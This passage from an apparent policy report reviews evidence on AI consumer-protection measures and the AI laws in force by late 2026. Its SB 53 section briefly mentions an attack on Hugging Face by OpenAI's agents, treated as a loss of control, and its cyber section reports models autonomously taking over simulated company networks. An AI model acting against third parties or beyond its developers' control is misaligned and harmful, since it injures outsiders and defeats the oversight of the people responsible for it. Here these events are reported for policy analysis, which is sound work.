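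In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues reported a larger drawback. They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the regulation led about a third of them to leave, while the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have been abusing people's data, and others had hardly any users. But a law also keeps out good apps if their developers decide that compliance is too expensive. The estimate relies largely on changes over time, so it is less reliable than a comparison with a store the law didn't affect would be.

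None of these studies measures how much harm the regulation prevented. Researchers can count cookies and apps, but if a company never sold a person's data, that person has no injury to report. The evidence is therefore much better on the GDPR's drawbacks than on its benefits, but this doesn't mean the drawbacks were larger.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The clearest successes had three things in common. Each aimed at a measurable outcome, such as deaths or fees. A limited number of manufacturers or banks had to comply, so regulators knew whom to check. In Britain, for example, 23 payment firms supplied data covering 95% of the relevant payments. The protection came with the product, so consumers didn't have to study a warning and change their behaviour. Seat belts are a partial exception and needed further laws.

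Measurement may matter less than it appears to, because researchers can demonstrate success only where they can measure it. A privacy rule that prevented much harm might never be listed among the successes. The other two conditions are easier to explain, since they reduce the number of people who must do the right thing.

| Condition | Harm to chatbot users | AI-enabled fraud | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
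| Measurable outcome | Partly: deaths are recorded, but the chatbot's role is often disputed | Mostly: victims know what they lost, but not whether AI was involved | Partly: employment is measurable, but AI's effect on it is hard to isolate |
| Few firms to supervise | Mostly: a few companies run the most popular chatbots | Yes for payment firms, no for criminals | No: almost any employer can replace staff with AI |
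| Fix built into the product | Partly: companies can set age limits and change how a chatbot responds to a crisis | Partly: firms can delay suspicious payments | No: the AI may be working exactly as intended |

Consumer protection could plausibly work for chatbots because they meet enough of the conditions. A notice that a chatbot is not a therapist resembles the repayment information on credit card statements, which achieved little. A chatbot that stops a dangerous conversation is more like a child-resistant bottle cap. The chatbot's maker would still need to show that it recognises danger reliably, which is much harder than testing whether a toddler can open a bottle.

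Regulators can make payment firms responsible for fraud losses whether or not the criminals used AI. Britain takes this approach, but it doesn't require online platforms to contribute to refunds, even though UK Finance traces 66% of scam cases to them. UK Finance has an interest in sharing the cost, since its members pay the refunds. But a platform that removed a fake investment advertisement could protect thousands of people before any of them contacted a bank.

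Job loss meets the conditions least well. Researchers could compare the later earnings of translators who got retraining or income support with those of similar translators who got neither, but that would test social policy rather than consumer protection.

These methods also need harms that happen often. Researchers can tell whether a new brake saves lives because there are thousands of crashes a year, but there has been no AI catastrophe to count. If a rule cut the annual risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 82% to 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the rule had worked.

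## Controlled experiments on dangers and safeguards

Researchers can learn about AI's dangers before a disaster happens by giving one group of people an AI model and comparing it with a group that doesn't get one. They can test a warning label the same way. If they assign people at random, the two groups should be alike on average, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI or the label. But volunteers may not behave as they would at home, and a simulated company may be easier or harder to attack than a real one.

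### Out-arguing professional persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

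In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives results in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
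|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters lost despite having every advantage the researchers could think of. They chose the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included seeing what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

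AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, so trying to spot lies gives consumers little protection.

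In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

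Whether it is reassuring that the effect fades depends on the harm. A voter persuaded by a chatbot in March may return to her earlier opinion before a November election, but a fraud succeeds if the victim stays convinced until the money leaves his account. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last longer.

The participants had also agreed to sit through the conversation and were paid for it, whereas the target of a scam can close the window. So AI can already persuade people under these conditions better than skilled humans can, but the experiments don't show how many people it could persuade outside a study, or whether it could get them to hand over their savings.

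### Novices in the laboratory

Many people fear that AI will help amateurs do dangerous biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of practical tasks. They randomly assigned participants to have access to either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

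That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial doesn't show that AI had no effect. So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Experts and superforecasters overestimated both groups, predicting success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

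The people with AI did tend to get further before failing. In an analysis of all the tasks combined, which the researchers had not planned in advance, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a dramatic effect unlikely for these novices and models. Safety filters can't explain why AI helped so little, because they were off.

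Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes more worrying results from December 2025. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a sensitive laboratory procedure, compared with using the internet alone. It also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because someone with a good written plan can still fail in the laboratory. Both concern models that were old by December 2026. METR's time horizon for the best models has grown many times over since the trial. Progress in software may not carry over to laboratory work, but a trial of mid-2025 models can't show that their successors are safe. Its results also don't cover trained biologists, who are better placed to notice an AI's mistakes.

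### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests whether AI can take over a simulated company network without human help.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Target | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Small, weakly defended network | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Same network | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Same network | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better-defended network | None |
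| December | GPT-6 Astra | Same better-defended network | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Same better-defended network | 12 of 12 |

No model had completed the first simulation before April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed another simulation, in three of ten attempts. The rise from three successes to six on the first simulation could be luck, since each version made only ten attempts.

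The December result is much harder to explain by luck. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts. The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, attributes to an unrelated technical fault. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass this test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

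Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at a median cost of only $168 and in a median time of about 15 hours. It also lists reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was there to respond, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access than AISI intended.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test's lack of a security team is little reassurance to a school with old computers and no security staff.

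*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Irregular, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article from June 2026, cautions that tests in artificial environments reveal only a limited amount about real use.

The risk to ordinary people depends partly on how soon criminals could get a model this capable without its safeguards. AISI thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, may have comparable abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. In 2025, such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on AISI's cyber tests, and AISI later found the gap had narrowed. If the forecast is right, hospitals and government departments have perhaps a year to improve their defences.

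### Labels that people believe

Several laws require labels on AI-generated content to protect people from deceptive AI. A label can help only if people notice it, believe it and then act differently.

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The argument moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect. People told that an AI wrote the argument were about as willing to share it as everyone else.

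Labels had more effect on news headlines. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers may give more weight to the source of a headline than to the source of an argument, because an argument also gives them reasons to judge.

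Images and video are a more obvious worry because people tend to trust what they see. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels on social media posts tended to lower belief in the posts' claims. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky ran a harder test in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), showing participants a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced but did not eliminate its influence, even among people who believed the warning.

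Partial labelling can also backfire. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false headlines more believable. The study looked at fact-checkers' warnings, but AI labels could have the same effect. If honest companies label their videos and swindlers don't, viewers may trust the swindlers' videos more.

The label was hard to miss in all these experiments because participants saw just one short text or video. Someone scrolling through hundreds of posts would presumably notice fewer labels, so the effects in everyday use are probably smaller.

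### Telling people they are talking to a machine

A spoken disclosure had a far larger effect on customers in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), an experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues. A financial services company phoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer, randomly assigning each to a person or a chatbot. Chatbots that did not say they were machines sold as much as experienced staff. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

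These customers were not volunteers in a study, and they could hang up. That may be why disclosure affected them so much more than Gallegos's participants, who had to read the message whoever wrote it. Disclosure led customers to turn down an offer they would otherwise have accepted, which helped them only if the offer was a bad one, so the drop in sales doesn't measure how well disclosure protected them. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly, so the effect may well be smaller now that so many people use chatbots.

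Reminders in a companion chatbot have a different purpose. Users already know that the companion is software, and lawmakers hope that repeating this will stop them from becoming dependent on it. An experiment on sales calls is poor evidence of whether that works. A reminder might weaken a user's attachment, or a lonely teenager might read it as a rejection.

A proper trial would have to last for weeks or months, and researchers have shown that this is possible. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks and randomly varied the kind of chatbot and conversation they had, but did not test reminders. People who used the chatbot more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

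A trial of that size could measure loneliness but not suicide attempts, which are much rarer. Suppose one user in 1,000 attempts suicide in a year, and reminders would prevent a quarter of those attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, researchers would need to follow about 440,000 people for a year, half of them with reminders. Few universities could run a trial that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could, if a regulator required it and independent researchers checked the results.

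### Warnings and training against fraud

AI can already write effective scam emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. Of those sent personalised emails that AI had researched and written, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary junk mail. AI could also write to many more people than the experts could.

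Employers usually respond to phishing with training. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues tested this training over eight months at a large American healthcare organisation. They sent ten fake scam emails to more than 19,500 employees, some of whom got a short lesson whenever they fell for one. Trained employees fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. One reason is that most people spent a minute or less on the lesson.

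An improvement of that size does little to protect an organisation that one click can expose. Suppose a scam email fools 20% of untrained staff and 18.3% of trained staff. If ten people receive it, training lowers the chance that at least one falls for it from 89% to 87%.

Warnings have worked better where people had time to think. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Susanne Scheibe and colleagues had callers warn past fraud victims about a scam by phone. Two or four weeks later, a researcher called and tried a fake scam on them. Those warned were less likely than unwarned victims to agree to it, even if the warning had described a different scam. A warning about the same scam produced more outright refusals, but its effect had weakened by the fourth week, while the effect of a warning about a different scam had not.

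That last result is useful because AI lets criminals change their story quickly. A bank that describes this month's scam in detail may be warning customers about one that criminals have already dropped. General advice, such as never moving money because of an unexpected call, should stay relevant longer.

Jeremy Burke and colleagues reported in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (2022) that short online lessons also made people less interested in fraudulent investment offers. The effect lasted for months, particularly with a reminder. The offers were hypothetical, so the study could not measure money saved. None of these trials tested whether warned customers could resist an AI that could answer their doubts one by one.

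### Checking ages

Age checks don't depend on a child heeding a warning, but they have to be accurate and hard to avoid. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), America's National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. On visa photographs, the average error was about three years, down from more than four in 2014. Accuracy varied with the person's sex and the quality of the picture.

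Suppose a chatbot company uses software to estimate people's ages from their appearance and admits anyone who looks at least 16. If the estimates are off by 3.1 years on average and the errors follow a bell curve, about three in ten 14-year-olds would get in, and three in ten 18-year-olds would be wrongly refused. Raising the limit to an apparent age of 20 would stop most of those 14-year-olds but would force many adults to prove their age another way, such as with a passport.

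Australia's government commissioned a trial of more than 60 age-checking products before its social media ban took effect. The Age Assurance Technology Trial concluded in 2025 that age checks could be private and effective, though no single method suited every case. Because it tested products, the trial could not show what teenagers would do when a website turned them away. Six months into the ban, most Australians aged 12 to 15 were still on social media.

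The best evidence on avoidance comes from American states that require age checks on pornography sites. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues compared internet searches in those states with searches elsewhere. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%.

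This study shows that an age check on one website can send people to another, although it was not a randomised trial and search data can't separate children from adults who didn't want to show identification. If a well-run chatbot turns a teenager away, they could end up using one with no safeguards, so a trial of age checks should follow the teenagers and not just count how many the company refused.

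### Overruling a shopping agent

Some customers now let AI choose products for them, and checking the AI's choice is a natural safeguard. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) uses a computer simulation to estimate how much this would help. The simulated AI agent is a formula, with biases based largely on published tests of language models. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time.

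The simulated market has six sellers and one platform. The platform decides how to rank the products and how much weight to give sellers' payments. The sellers decide how much to pay and how far to tailor their descriptions to the agent's biases. Each learns by trial and error what is most profitable. Affonso measures customers' gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and compares this with the gain in a fair market, where the platform ranks by quality and the sellers describe their products honestly.

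Customers lost 37.1% of their gain when both the platform and the sellers learned to exploit the agent, and 27.0% when only the platform did. When only the sellers did, customers ended up 9.6% better off, because the platform still ranked by quality and the best sellers could afford the most persuasive descriptions. The exploitation required no agreement between the platform and the sellers, so a competition authority looking for a secret deal would not find one.

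Affonso then let customers ignore the agent some of the time and pick the best product themselves.

| How often customers overrule the agent | Loss to customers |
|---|---|
| Never | 37.1% |
| 1 time in 10 | 33.7% |
| 3 times in 10 | 24.5% |
| Half the time | 15.1% |

Occasional checking therefore removes little of the harm, and someone who checks half of all purchases loses much of the convenience of using an agent. The simulation also overstates how much checking helps, because it assumes that customers who overrule the agent always find the highest-quality product. Real customers would sometimes choose a worse product than the agent did.

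The headline figure may be too high in another respect. Affonso also ran the simulation with 4, 10, 18 and 36 sellers, and the loss was smaller each time, between 17% and 30%. Real agents may also improve, and real customers, unlike the simulated ones, can leave a platform that keeps sending them poor products.

When Affonso removed the agent's biases, the loss disappeared without customers checking anything. That favours fixing the agent over asking people to supervise it. However, Affonso only had to set a number in a formula to zero, and a developer can't remove a bias from a language model that easily. A regulator could at least measure the bias in real agents by showing them the same products in a different order and recording how often their choice changed.

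## AI laws in force: what they require and whether they are obeyed

By December 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Europe had passed laws requiring several safeguards that researchers test, including age checks and reminders that a chatbot is not a person. But some of the strictest laws had not yet taken effect, and others were only months old.

### Rules that protect consumers

| Law | Main duty | Start | Penalty | Enforcer |
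|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first AI companion law | Respond to signs of suicidal thinking; remind users that they are talking to AI | 5 November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day | State attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | Respond to suicidal thinking; protect users known to be minors | 1 January 2026 | At least $1,000 per violation | Injured users |
| US Take It Down Act (duties of platforms) | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | 19 May 2026 | Up to $53,088 per violation | Federal Trade Commission |
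| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Do not supply AI for making such images without consent | 2 December 2026 | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities |
| New York's S. 9051-B | Keep 12 "unsafe" chatbot features away from minors | 1 January 2027 | Up to $25,000 per violation | State attorney general |
| California's SB 1119 | Assess risks to children, protect them by default and submit to audits | 1 July 2027 | Up to $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |

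California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, as the law firm Olshan explains in *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025).

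This design has two weaknesses. A company that ignores the law may face no claim until somebody gets hurt. The special duties to minors also apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks about age can avoid most of them.

SB 1119, which became law in September 2026, removes the second weakness. From July 2027, operators must either find out how old their users are or give everyone the protections meant for children, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download*. Operators that admit children must offer parental controls and set protective defaults. They may not sell children's personal data.

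Operators must also assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and let an independent auditor check their compliance. The lead auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury, according to the summary of the law on CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). California's attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can request the full report if there is cause, but must keep that report confidential, so parents choosing a chatbot may never learn which companies did badly.

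SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties toward users known to be minors, though it keeps the suicide procedure for all users. The new protections for children start in July 2027. If the deletion takes effect sooner, children in California will have neither the old protections nor the new ones until then.

New York also passed a mild law first and a strict one later. Since November 2025, the first law has required companies that run AI companions to watch for signs of suicidal thinking and direct the user to crisis services, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. In May 2026, The Business Council (2026), a New York business lobby, asked legislators to give that law time to work before adding another, saying companies were still working to comply.

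Governor Kathy Hochul signed the stricter law on 28 October. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists 12 features that a chatbot may not use with anyone under 18. The chatbot may not claim to be human or to have feelings, flatter the child, or encourage the child to keep their conversations secret. A company may offer these features only after checking that the user is an adult, and it can't rely on the user's word.

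New York's law on AI "companions" covers almost any chatbot that adapts to its user, including many not marketed as companions, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). Customer service bots and some research tools are exempt, but only if they can't discuss other topics.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could make it harder to enforce (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague (Atkins, 2026, *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*).

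The rule for one of the 12 features, for example, bars a chatbot from using what a child said about his or her health or well-being in an earlier session. Read literally, this bans a chatbot from remembering that a girl talked about self-harm last week, even to respond more carefully today. The attorney general might never sue over that, but a cautious company could erase the memory anyway.

The Business Council opposed a version that would have let individuals sue for punitive damages. Hochul signed one that leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek damages and ask a court to order a company to destroy data and the algorithms trained on it. Families therefore depend on one busy office to take up their case, unless they sue under another law.

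### Fake intimate images

The Take It Down Act protects people who may never have used AI. Since May 2025, it has been a federal crime under the act to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of someone without their consent, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* (2026). In April 2026, an Ohio man became the first person convicted under the act.

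Since May 2026, websites and apps that carry users' content have had to remove a nonconsensual intimate image, and identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation.

The FTC began enforcing the Take It Down Act by sending letters before the deadline to remind Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others of the law, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The FTC said they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal.

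In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that miss the 48-hour limit. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) describes actions the agency announced in late October and early November, including a lawsuit over supermarket prices, but mentions none under the Take It Down Act. It also reports that the FTC has completed 14 cases and won more than $80 million for consumers under a 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and governments. The FTC has had two more years to enforce that rule, so the comparison is a little unfair, but those cases are an example of enforcement that goes beyond letters.

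Removal also comes late for the victim, because the 48 hours start only after someone has published the image and the victim has found it. The EU's ban applies earlier, to the AI systems that make the images. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology company, describes it as a ban on nudifier apps. The ban began on 2 December 2026, too recently to judge whether app makers obey it. People who run an app from outside Europe and have no assets there would be hard to fine, though app stores could still remove the app.

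### Old consumer laws applied to chatbots

The FTC can also use its general power to stop deceptive and unfair practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Such an order is not an accusation that a company broke the law.

The FTC had earlier finished a case against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service could match a human lawyer unless it had evidence. The FTC has also cancelled an order, so a count of past orders would overstate how many remain in force. In December 2025, it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

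On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws that don't mention AI. They accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, exposing children to harm and collecting minors' personal information without adequate safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI says it has introduced protections for younger users and will keep improving them. No court has ruled on the claims.

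The states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, and the profits OpenAI made from those it harmed. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to restrict the company's development of self-improving models, and that Florida filed a similar lawsuit in June. The suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). That settlement suggests that old laws can cost even a very large company a meaningful amount.

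General laws are already in force, but nobody knows whether they treat a chatbot's flattery as deception until a judge decides. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) points out that each state sued in its own courts. The eight judges could therefore reach different answers.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put detailed duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and medical devices. A general-purpose model has no single use, so lawmakers added separate duties for such models before adopting the Act in 2024.

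The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers must document how their models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

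The Commission has only been able to fine developers since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Few fines would therefore be likely by December 2026, even if developers were ignoring the rules.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. They include keeping records, checking training data for bias and making sure a person can oversee the system. But the technical standards that companies needed were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. An amending law entered into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

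The first group of duties will have taken about 79 months to go from proposal to effect, and the second about 87. That is close to the average of 93 months that America's workplace safety agency took to issue a standard. If biased software rejects a European for a job in 2026, ordinary discrimination law still protects that person, but the Act does not yet require the employer or the software company to look for the bias.

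### American rules for frontier developers

| Rule | Main duty | Start | Penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | State attorney general |
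| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed September 2026 | None | None |

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

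Under SB 53, developers write their own frameworks, and the law mainly requires them to follow these and be honest about them. It doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company with a weak framework could comply fully.

The duty to report critical safety incidents also covers a developer's loss of control of a model only if the model causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it as a loss of control. Governor Gavin Newsom later cited the attack in an executive order and asked experts to recommend changes to state law. The proposals they will consider, none of which is yet law, include a wider definition of a critical incident, independent auditors inside the laboratories and an emergency shutoff for frontier models, according to Blank Rome.

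New York legislators originally passed a tougher bill than California's. Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with penalties one-tenth as high as those in the original bill. However, a company that follows similar rules in both states can spend less on lawyers and more on the work itself.

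Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier developers, in SB 315, and Maryland's government is drafting recommendations on outside audits and 72-hour incident reports.

The White House accord has no legal force. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the six companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. A company could withdraw without penalty, but the FTC or a state might be able to sue it for deception if it kept advertising a promise it was breaking.

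### Can Washington cancel state laws?

A week before New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. In the order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them, and asked for a legislative proposal that Congress could pass.

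Congress can override state law, but has shown little willingness to do so without a federal replacement. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In late October 2026, the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Trump was then warning states not to regulate it, but they kept legislating.

Court challenges may be the more immediate threat. Industry associations have signalled that they will keep challenging laws such as California's children's safety package on First Amendment free-speech grounds. They could argue that a ban on flattery or on expressing opinions restricts speech. A judge could suspend the law while deciding the case, so it may protect nobody even after its start date.

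### One violation or seventeen

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for outsiders to check compliance. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use automated tools to screen job applicants to get an independent audit each year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

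For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool largely replaces or outweighs human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, has a tool that falls outside it, or doesn't use one at all.

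An employer whose audit shows bias also has a reason not to publish it, because applicants could use the numbers in a discrimination lawsuit. The likely penalty for not publishing is a small fine, and only if someone notices.

The city's consumer protection department relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and received only two in the first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York state comptroller. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about such tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

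City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors' cases were only possible violations, but the large difference suggests that the city found so few more because its search was poor than because the companies were complying.

A report of "no violations" therefore means little without knowing how many companies the regulator checked and how well. Suppose 20% of companies break a rule, and an inspector recognises half of the violations. Each check then has a 10% chance of finding one. After ten checks, the chance of having found nothing is

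*0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%*.

After 50 checks, it is about 0.5%. A regulator learns something about the industry from 50 clean inspections, but almost nothing from a lack of complaints if it has made no inspections.

### What made banks test for bias

US law has prohibited discrimination in lending since the 1970s, and lenders have used statistical scoring for most of that time. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others about how lenders comply. Every interviewee at an institution covered by these laws described a team responsible for fair lending, and almost all believed they had to test their models for bias. Companies outside these laws don't reliably have such teams.

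The interviewees gave most of the credit to government examiners, who visit lenders routinely, even when no one has complained. Customers can also sue, but the banks' lawyers worried less about that. One told Black and colleagues that, without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review."

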